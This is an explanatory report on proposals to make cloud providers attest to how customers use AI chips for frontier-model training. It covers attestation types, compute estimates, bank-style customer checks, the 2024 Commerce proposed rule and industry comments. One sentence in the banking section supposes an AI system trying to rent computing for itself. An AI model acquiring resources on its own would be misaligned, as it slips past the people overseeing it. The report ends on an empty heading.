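# Cloud provider attestation requirements under AI regulation

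## What it means for a cloud provider to attest

Cloud provider attestation is a formal statement in which a company that rents out computing tells a regulator how its customers have used its AI chips. An attestation requirement is a law that requires such statements. These proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the developers that train them. A developer knows how much computing it used, what data it trained on and which safety tests it ran, but a regulator often has to rely on what the developer reports. Many developers rent their chips, so their cloud providers also hold records of the work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks keep records and check identities to stop money laundering.

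### Training and serving a frontier model

A frontier model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer spreads the work over thousands of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Each group of chips processes a share of the training text and calculates how far off the model's predictions are. The chips then exchange corrections over a fast network, adjust the weights and start on the next batch. A large run can take months.

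*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict, and so to compress, the information in text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring ones.

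Running the model to answer requests is called inference. To serve the public, the developer loads copies of the weights onto many groups of chips, and each group handles a stream of users' questions. The same chips can be used for training or inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and development and half for inference. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. Research and development covers more than training. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final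 training runs, so a provider that sees a developer using a hundred thousand chips cannot conclude from the number alone that a new frontier model is coming.

Cloud companies usually log and bill the use of AI chips in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip allocated to a customer for one hour. Lawmakers and researchers usually measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Because GPU-hours measure time rather than work done, a chip that sits idle for an hour still adds a GPU-hour to the bill.

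### The parties

One AI model can depend on several companies, as a data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Nvidia designed the chips, Oracle owns them and is the cloud provider, and OpenAI is the developer that uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site holds computing power equal to about one million Nvidia H100 chips. The site's computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts.

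Each of these companies can know different things. The company that runs the buildings can measure electricity and cooling. The cloud provider knows which machines it allocated to which account, and for how long. Only the developer normally knows what its code was doing. There may also be a reseller, which buys capacity from a cloud provider and rents it to customers the provider may not know. The regulator is outside this chain of companies. In the United States, the agency most involved so far is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Department of Commerce.

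The cloud provider and the AI developer sometimes belong to the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, but Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory run on chips that their parent companies own. SpaceX develops models and also rents out computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Heim and colleagues count in-house computing as cloud provision so that a company cannot escape oversight by labelling its use internal. Under that definition, a company would have to file a statement about its own laboratory's training run, but the statement would not be independent because the company would be reporting on itself.

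### Three kinds of attestation

Lawyers, accountants and computer engineers use the word attestation to mean different things. Suppose a provider rented 20,000 chips to a developer from 1 March to 29 April. A regulator wants confirmation that the developer used those chips for those dates, and no other chips in the provider's data centres.

A signed attestation is a responsible person's formal statement of fact to the regulator, with penalties if it is false. Rules often call it a certification. In the example, an executive of the provider would sign a letter that gives the figures. The regulator would rely on the threat of punishment and need not see any logs. The executive might lie, or might unknowingly rely on a record that missed a second account, which the developer had opened in a subsidiary's name. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies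 publish how they divide up their computing, and recommend a channel that punishes misreporting. They accept that executives could still deceive, and that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They argue for penalties because a chief executive and board who must answer for a figure have good reason to get it checked first.

An audited attestation is an independent auditor's report on whether a company's statement is correct. Here the auditor would compare the letter with the provider's billing database, pick machines at random and trace who had them, and look for accounts with a common owner. The regulator now depends on the auditor's skill and independence, and on how much access the provider gave. An honest auditor can still reach the wrong answer if the sample misses the machines that matter, or if someone altered the database before the audit began. Dean and Larsen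 want each published disclosure to include the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error rate. A regulator would learn more from these than from a passing result alone.

Remote attestation is a message that shows a distant party what hardware and software are running. It is signed with a key built into the chip, so no person has to sign it. The regulator's computer could query all 20,000 chips and check each signature against the manufacturer's records. An executive cannot simply rewrite a signed reply, although an attacker who extracted a key could forge one. Even genuine replies do not identify the customer or reveal another 5,000 chips that nobody queried, so somebody still has to count the machines to confirm that there are no others.

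These methods can support one another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four ways to check developers and operators: audits, hardware, software logs that are hard to falsify, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Better logs would give auditors better evidence, and a protected employee could expose a false letter that no auditor had reason to doubt.

### The claims a regulator might want

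The claims easiest to support concern the provider's own business. They become harder as they move into the developer's.

A provider attests first to the customer's identity. It already has the customer's name and means of payment, and it can ask for company documents and the identity of the owners. This is called customer identification, or "know your customer" (KYC), and other industries have done it for years. It is least reliable when the customer is a shell company or a reseller.

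The provider can get the number of chips the customer used, and for how long, from its billing records. The example above comes to 20,000 × 60 × 24, or 28.8 million GPU-hours. If a customer rents several types of chip, simply adding up the hours can be misleading, because a new chip may do several times as much computing in an hour as an old one. Dean and Larsen would convert the totals to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI defines that unit by comparing the chips' highest advertised speeds for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers.

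An invoice does not show whether a job was training or inference. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably develop ways to distinguish the two using basic technical data on how the hardware is used, without reading the customer's code, but they list robustness against evasion as an unsolved problem. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear even when nobody is hiding anything, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which is inference done for training. Dean and Larsen classify such work as internal inference.

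The next claim is how much training compute a model took, in FLOP. A simple estimate is

C = N × t × P × u

where N is the number of chips, t is the time in seconds, P is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that peak which the run achieved. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. For 20,000 of them over 60 days, the first three terms multiply to about 2.1 × 10^26. At 30% utilisation the run took 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it took just over 10^26. The bill is the same in both cases, yet a legal threshold of 10^26 would catch only the second. The peak speed itself depends on the number format, and falls by half if the developer trained with 16-bit numbers. A provider also has to know which jobs belonged to the model in question, and if the developer split the run between two cloud companies, neither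 can give the total alone.

It is harder for a provider to verify what data the developer trained on and which safety tests it ran. Two of the main sources seem to disagree on whether this is possible. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a provider could not verify such details without direct access to the customer's code and data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that parties could verify the origin of training data and compliance with safety-testing protocols now or in the near future. Much of the difference depends on whether the developer cooperates. The board describes a developer and an evaluator who agree on a program, then run it on a private model and a private set of test questions using confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted while processing it. Each side learns only the result. A provider has no comparable way to check if its customer declines to take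 part, and a test result does not by itself establish that the developer tested the model it later released.

The hardest claim for a provider to attest is probably which model it is serving. A provider could in principle compare a digital fingerprint of the weights on its chips with the fingerprint of a model that the regulator has on file. But the weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets, copies may run in many data centres under several providers, and any later adjustment to the model changes the fingerprint. The attestation would also have to be renewed repeatedly, because it holds only for the moment of the check, whereas a statement about a completed training run can be final.

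### Where the law stands in December 2026

Two existing practices are easy to confuse with provider attestation. A customer check establishes who is renting the chips, but a provider can complete it before the customer has run anything. A developer's own report describes training, but it comes from the company under scrutiny. The compute figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* are of this type, and the company plans to let outside evaluators verify them. Verification would bring them closer to an audited attestation, but the account would still be the developer's. Requiring the cloud provider to attest would add a statement from a company with separate records and, if it has no stake in the developer, separate interests.

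No law in force appears to oblige a cloud provider to attest to how a developer trained a frontier model. The nearest American proposal, a draft rule from the Department of Commerce (2024), would have made US providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when a foreign person trained a large model. The draft imposed no immediate obligations, as Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* noted, and no final rule appears to have followed. The US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 bases its licence requirement on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In Congress, the Cloud Security Act, a bill that two House members introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily,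 as IANS (2026) reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers.

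## Why regulators look to the cloud provider

Heim and colleagues propose duties for cloud providers to supplement those of AI developers. They argue that demanding fuller reports from developers would not be enough, because developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. They add that neither the 2023 American executive order on AI nor the EU's draft AI Act gave regulators a practical way to gather evidence or make spot checks. Their argument depends on five premises: frontier training needs a great deal of computing, outsiders can see and count the machines, few companies supply them, those companies already know their customers, and they can cut a customer off.

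### The argument for involving providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that training compute has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and cites an estimate of $50 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Heim and colleagues calculate that a developer would need around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP. The earlier formula for training compute gives about 38,000 at the chip's 16-bit speed. With either figure, a regulator could set a threshold that hardly any customer would reach, leaving out the universities, small firms and individuals who rent far less.

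Chips are also easier to track than a model's data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. A chip is a physical object with a known top speed, and developers want thousands of them in one place. Outsiders can still find only some of these places. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had counted more than 60 very large AI data centres by July 2026, including some still under construction, which together accounted for about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That count doesn't show where most of the chips are, which is a reason to ask the companies that run them.

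Such data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent computing instead. One provider can serve several developers, so a regulator deals with fewer companies, and the provider can identify the few customers large enough to matter. Providers also learn about these customers early. Egan and Heim point out that a customer who wants tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing usually negotiates with a sales team, and has to ask in advance because chips are scarce. They expect most customers either to stay far below a frontier threshold or to go well past it. For a customer who adds capacity gradually, the provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

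The last premise is that a cloud provider can reduce or end a customer's access at any time, whereas a company that exports chips cannot take them back or control what the buyer does with them. Partly for this reason, Egan and Heim preferred monitored access to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They also feared that a ban would reduce American providers' market share and push China to build its own capacity.

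### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues describe the provider as a securer, a record keeper, a verifier and an enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects the developer's weights, algorithms and training data from theft. It guards its data centers, keeps firmware up to date and stops one customer from reaching another's data. Large providers already do this for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues think these measures would probably defeat opportunistic attackers if the developer also protects its own accounts, but would not stop well-funded, persistent experts.

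As a record keeper, the cloud provider stores usage data, most of which it already collects for billing, so the work is largely passive. After an incident, investigators could use the records to find out who trained or ran the system that caused it. Governments could also use anonymous totals to follow trends in AI development. Heim and colleagues rate this role as highly feasible.

As a verifier, a cloud provider would check what developers say about how they use its chips. If a developer said it had trained several small models, none large enough to trigger a legal duty, the provider would compare that account with the pattern of use on its machines and refer any mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky customers, similar to selective tax audits, and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

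As an enforcer, the provider refuses, slows or ends access. It might withhold the chips for a large run until the developer proves it has notified the government. It could also write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. Closing an account is easy, but blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider normally cannot see which model a customer is running.

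Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate question. A provider might keep records for years and hand them over only under a warrant, or the law might require it to report every large run. Attestation is a form of reporting, and what the provider must do to support it depends on the claim. An executive needs only good records to attest to a total of 28.8 million GPU-hours, but attesting that those hours went into a single model also requires verification.

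### The comparison with banks

Governments already use private companies as intermediaries in other industries. Airlines must verify passengers' identities, and some countries require telephone companies to keep records of customers' activity. The closest model is banking, which Egan and Heim examine in most detail.

American law requires banks to identify their customers and those customers' real owners, assess each customer's risk, examine the risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, enforces these duties and analyses the reports. Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers do much the same for customers near the computing threshold. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and owners, check them against government registers and sanctions lists,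 and ask what the computing was for. It would then watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, such as signs of training from a customer who had said it would only run an existing model. Customers with unclear funding, or who asked for far more computing than today's leading models need, might match a "high-risk" profile that the provider had to report. The checks would also help ensure that a real legal entity was renting the chips, not an AI system trying to acquire computing for itself.

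The history of these banking rules is a warning. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting theirs into smaller ones. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. A developer could similarly split up a large project. Shell companies were also a problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a disclosure rule due in January 2024 would expose more of the people behind them, but expected determined actors to keep hiding.

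In one respect cloud providers have the easier job. Far fewer companies can host frontier training than can open a bank account, and each of them has few customers large enough to check. In other respects the comparison breaks down:

- A bank handles the payment itself and knows the amount, the payer and the payee. A cloud provider knows the amount of computing but usually not what the job was.
- Money laundering is a crime, and banks look for signs of it. Training a large model is a lawful business, so a provider has no comparable offence to look for unless a law creates one, for example by requiring notice before a large run.
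- A deposit has a definite size when the customer makes it. Computing accumulates over months, and Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the computing of the training itself. A customer's total may therefore pass a threshold that no single run has reached.
- Banks have international institutions behind them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. The Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units. Egan and Heim proposed an intergovernmental body for computing because cloud providers had no equivalent.

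The comparison with banking therefore supports customer identification better than it supports claims about training. Bank-style identity checks can show a regulator who is renting the chips, but banking has no method for determining what a customer computed.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership data support the premise that few companies supply the computing. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The industry calls these five companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

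Sales in 2026 were more widely spread. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports that hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion and all other customers for $47.5 billion, or 44%. The growth rates he gives imply that the other customers' share was about 31% a year earlier. These customers include industrial companies, AI developers and "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. The figures do not contradict Epoch AI's 71%, because they cover one quarter's sales by one chipmaker and leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. But they suggest that a rule covering only the five hyperscalers would miss much of the new supply. The trend may not last, since the neoclouds' share fell slightly from the previous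 quarter and NVIDIA has become more selective about helping to finance them.

Even where ownership is concentrated, a single developer may use many providers. The table draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and on Forlini's account of Anthropic's share prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

| Developer | Where it gets its computing | Who could attest to its use |
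|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; has also signed with Amazon and Google | Several outside providers, each for its own part |
| Anthropic | Rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and also from Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave | Several outside providers, each for its own part |
| xAI | Mostly uses the Memphis data centres of its parent company, SpaceX | SpaceX |
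| Google DeepMind | Uses Google's own chips | Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Mostly uses Meta's own chips; also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Meta for most of it, outside providers for the rest |

A threshold matters because a duty to investigate every large customer would produce many reports with no bearing on frontier models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that five frontier developers together used less than half of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

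### Computing outside a provider's view

When a developer runs its own data centres, regulators have no outside provider to ask, and Anthropic is moving in this direction. Forlini reports that around 30 September 2026 it began signing purchase commitments and leases for a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will secure the sites and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. One of its motives is to depend less on suppliers that compete with it and might learn about its business from how it uses their chips. A law that made providers collect more information would strengthen that motive.

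Heim and colleagues count in-house computing as cloud provision. Their definition would close this gap, but Egan and Heim thought that an American agency would probably need new legal authority to apply it. According to Epoch AI, Meta has no cloud division, so a law that covered only companies that rent out chips would omit its machines, which made up roughly 10% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. For leases like Anthropic's, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the landlord or the tenant counts as the provider.

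Developers also spread their work over several providers, often for ordinary reasons. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns jobs to different chips in different clouds, which lowers its costs. Dividing a single training run is harder because its chips have to exchange data quickly, and Egan and Heim expected developers to keep preferring large connected clusters. A run that moved from one provider to another could still stay below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total, so they notice a customer whose pace would cross the threshold if it continued. When a run uses several providers at once, somebody has to add up their reports, which requires a common format.

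Providers could also look for shared customers themselves. With a cryptographic method called private set intersection, two companies can find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on this and note that the antitrust agencies had already accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats.

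A provider that rents computing to a reseller may also not know who ultimately uses it. Microsoft, for example, rents some computing from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. Such a neocloud could truthfully attest that its customer was Microsoft and know nothing about the developer. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate this subletting where it is relevant, but the findings would be only as reliable as the reseller's records. Their scheme would also cover only providers with enough chips to take a customer past the threshold, so smaller clouds would be exempt even if one customer used several of them.

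A developer could instead choose a provider in a country with no such duties. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. It cites a separate, very uncertain estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but considers smuggling unlikely to close much of the gap with the American hyperscalers. For overseeing individual models, however, the size of a single cluster matters more than the national total. A developer with 100,000 H100s in one place would have more chips than Heim and colleagues estimate are needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, although some of the smuggled chips were slower A100s.

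Both groups of researchers say the duties must become international. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy and keep the threat of withholding American chips in reserve. That threat is now weaker against China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' advertised speeds. It may work better on countries that still depend on American suppliers.

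Developers may also get dangerous capabilities from less computing, which would undermine the first premise. Egan and Heim concede that some specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing much computing, and they leave those to other safeguards. For general-purpose models, they propose reviewing the threshold regularly. Better training methods would be a reason to lower it, since developers could then get the same capability from fewer operations. Falling prices complicate the review because they let more developers afford large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so a run that cost $50 million would cost about $23 million three years later. A regulator that lowered the threshold while prices fell would soon have many more customers to watch, which would weaken an argument that depends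 on there being few.

### Cost and competition

Customer checks are expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect a much smaller burden on cloud providers, because few customers would cross the threshold and the providers that served them would be large. They also expect these customers to have most of the documents ready, having already given them to their banks. These arguments come from the scheme's proponents, and they hold only while the threshold stays high.

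The government would have costs too. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, and a new office for AI would need people able to question a provider's engineers. Egan and Heim worry that the providers would know more than their regulator. They welcome Microsoft's earlier call for customer checks as a sign of goodwill, but recommend that the government bring in outside experts to keep the industry from controlling its own oversight.

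The duties could also help the largest companies. A small cloud provider has fewer customers to share the cost of lawyers and monitoring software, and some of them might move to a hyperscaler. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that American and British competition authorities were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers, but they expect only a limited effect, since the duties would fall on providers that can support large-scale AI and on customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. By 2026 those providers included neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which, as Tunguz notes, lack the hyperscalers' cash flow. Compliance costs would matter more to them than to Microsoft, though they would probably still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

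## Proposed duties to identify customers and report training runs

The main American attempt to give cloud providers such duties was a rule that the Department of Commerce proposed on 29 January 2024 in response to two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, dealt with AI and told Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains which duty came from which order, a distinction that became important when a new president revoked one of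 the orders.

### Who the rule covered

The rule would have applied to any US person offering "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software of their own choosing. It had no minimum size and included free trials. American resellers counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of American companies did not. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure includes only a core group of cloud providers, while the high one adds every American telecommunications reseller in case they all resell computing.

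Where several companies share a data centre, the duty would fall on the one that supplies the computing. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an archived copy of the proposed text, includes an example in which an American company trains a model for a foreign one on machines in a third company's building. The American company, not the owner of the building, would have to report the training run. In another example, an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits would also have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a model of the relevant kind.

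The proposal was designed to monitor foreign users of American chips. The rule would have stopped applying to an account once the provider had verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was an individual who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Commerce would therefore have received no routine reports from Microsoft about OpenAI, or from Amazon about Anthropic, unless the developer had a foreign beneficial owner or was training a model on a foreign company's behalf.

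### Identification and yearly certification

Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme suited to its size, products and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect:

- the customer's name, address and beneficial owners, and the places from which it would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
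- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

The provider could verify identity with documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If it could not, its programme would have to explain when it would refuse, restrict or close the account. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce decided against requiring national identity numbers because earlier commenters had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

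The provider would then certify the programme to Commerce and recertify it every year. In the first certification, it would describe its verification methods, state how many customers it had, list its foreign resellers, and give details of every foreign account it had failed to verify, including the date on which it would close the account. It would also list the tools it used to detect the training of a large model and attest that its programme met the rule's standards. In later years it would also attest that it had reviewed the programme, updated it for new services and threats, counted its failures to identify customers, and recorded how it resolved each one.

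This is a signed attestation in the sense used here, but it covers the provider's own procedures. A provider could truthfully certify an excellent programme every year without telling the government what any customer had trained. Commerce could ask for a copy of the programme, due within ten days, assess the programme itself or request an audit. It also asked the public whether the final rule should require regular audits, by outsiders or by the provider's own staff.

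A provider could avoid most of these duties by showing Commerce that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse of its services. The exemption did not cover the duty to report training runs.

To address the subletting of cloud capacity, the proposal would require foreign resellers to run their own customer identification programmes. The American provider would collect their certifications each year and pass them on to Commerce. If it learned that a reseller had not fixed a known failure, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

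### What triggered a training report

A provider had to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model. Commerce's definition of knowledge, which resembled the one in its export regulations, included being certain of a fact and being aware that it was highly probable. Commerce could infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

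The proposal covered models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Examples included finding software vulnerabilities, generating misinformation, and tricking people into revealing information. The proposed text set no numerical threshold for training compute, but Commerce planned to publish technical conditions later and said they might include one.

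A provider had to submit the report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. The rule treated a proposed deal as a transaction, so a provider might have to report before training began. The table lists the information the report had to contain and where a provider could expect to find it.

| Content of the report | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and owners | Sign-up records |
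| Payment details; internet addresses and times of access | Billing and access logs |
| Model of the main AI chip | The provider's allocation records |
| Estimated number of operations | Chips and hours from the provider; utilisation usually from the customer |
| Expected start and completion dates of training | Rental dates from the contract; training dates from the customer |
| How the customer stores and protects the model's weights | The customer |
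| Security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code | The customer |

The filer had to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete". Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That seems far too low for a document that includes four years of another company's security incidents, especially when a false statement could lead to prosecution.

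The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations carried a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### One customer's path through the rule

Suppose that a Norwegian developer called Northlight wants to rent chips from an American provider, and that Commerce has set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Northlight applies for an account in February. It supplies its address and payment details, and names two beneficial owners, a founder with 40% of the company and an investor with 30%. The provider checks both names and the company's registration, then opens the account.

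On 1 March, Northlight starts using 20,000 H100s on a 60-day contract. It tells the provider that it is training one model and expects 30% utilisation. The run will take about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the earlier formula, which is below the threshold. A cautious provider might report the run anyway, because higher utilisation could take it past the threshold and the rule covered transactions that "could result" in a covered model.

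On 10 April, Northlight asks to extend the rental to 100 days to keep training the same model. This raises the expected total to about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule expressly covered arrangements that changed in this way, so the provider has until 25 April to report. It fills in the customer's details and chip type from its own records, but has to ask Northlight how it protects its weights and whether it has had any security incidents. The section on training reports made no exception for a customer that refused to answer.

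If Northlight had rented the chips through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had to report to the provider by 25 April, and the provider to Commerce by 10 May. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, renting 20,000 chips for 100 days costs $96 million, so a provider that ignored the duty could face a civil penalty of up to $192 million.

When Northlight's training ends on 8 June, the provider has nothing further to file unless Commerce asks. The proposed rule required providers to correct any report that was inaccurate when filed and to answer follow-up questions within 15 days, but it did not require them to report the final amount of compute used. Commerce would have had a certified forecast of the training compute, based partly on the customer's estimates.

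### Objections to the knowledge trigger

Northlight was open about its plans. If it had asked for 40 more days without giving a reason, the provider would have known how many GPU-hours it was selling but not whether they were all used to train one model. Most of the technical criticism of the rule concerned cases like this.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, told Commerce that providers cannot monitor customers' workloads. It added that their staff would probably be unable to judge whether software met the technical conditions. It argued that penalties and a vague definition would force providers to report every foreign customer who worked with any AI model.

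The objection is strongest for a provider with thousands of small accounts and weaker for the few that can host a frontier training run, because those few negotiate directly with their largest customers. The definition of knowledge did not by itself oblige a provider to inspect anyone's code. But the certification form called for a description of the provider's tools for detecting large training runs, which implied that Commerce expected some monitoring, and neither provision made clear how much.

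The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own certification of whether its model met the conditions. This would protect an honest provider if a customer lied, but the government would again depend on the customer's word. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, suggested that foreign customers report directly to the government when they use a very large amount of computing. The provider would only check that they had done so.

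BSA's version keeps more of the benefit of involving the provider, whose records show that a customer has rented enough chips to need a notice. It also resembles the enforcement role that Heim and colleagues describe. However, the provider would not confirm anything in the customer's report.

BSA recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in Order 14110. It conceded that this test would miss powerful smaller models and would include some customers who use the chips for other purposes, since providers cannot tell those uses apart. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) thought the conditions would have to depend on the amount of computing capacity and the type of infrastructure, because providers can see nothing else, but it also called capacity a poor indicator of risk. Both associations opposed the rule as drafted, but their comments supported a simpler trigger based on what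 a provider can count.

### Other public comments

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil-liberties group, argued that almost any large model could meet Commerce's definition, since models that only produce text and images can help with misinformation. It also argued that the training reports would force many providers to break the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant for such customer records. BSA made the same objection. CDT did not think the law prevented Commerce from requiring providers to keep records, but it warned that stores of identity documents would attract hackers.

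Other critics doubted that identity checks would work. They cited the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded in 2023 that the checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) pointed out that attackers can use stolen identities or other people's compromised machines. This is a serious problem for Order 13984, since a hacker may need only a cheap server for a few days. It matters less for frontier training, where a customer spending tens of millions of dollars over several months would find it harder to hide behind a stolen credit card, though it could still use a shell company.

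Estimates of the rule's cost varied widely. Commerce expected an identity check to take 20 minutes and cost $39, and estimated the rule's total yearly cost at about $270,000 to $172 million. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The bank figures may exaggerate what a cloud provider would spend, but Commerce had assumed only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year per firm. Commerce also read the rule as covering services that speed up websites or translate their names into numerical addresses, which can have far more customers, few of them involved in training AI.

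CCIA also questioned Commerce's legal authority. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate transactions with a foreign connection during a declared emergency. CCIA argued that providers would have to check all their customers, including Americans, to find out which were foreign, and that the Act gave Commerce no power over purely American transactions.

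Many commenters wanted Commerce to separate the AI reports from the identity checks. CCIA (2024) and ten other associations asked for this in a joint letter, and suggested limiting the reports to countries of concern. They said providers did not readily have information about customers' training or security practices. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommended going ahead with the identity checks but delaying the AI reports until allied countries agreed to matching rules, because developers might otherwise move to foreign providers. They also favoured a compute threshold that Commerce would adjust over time.

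### Two proposals with computing thresholds

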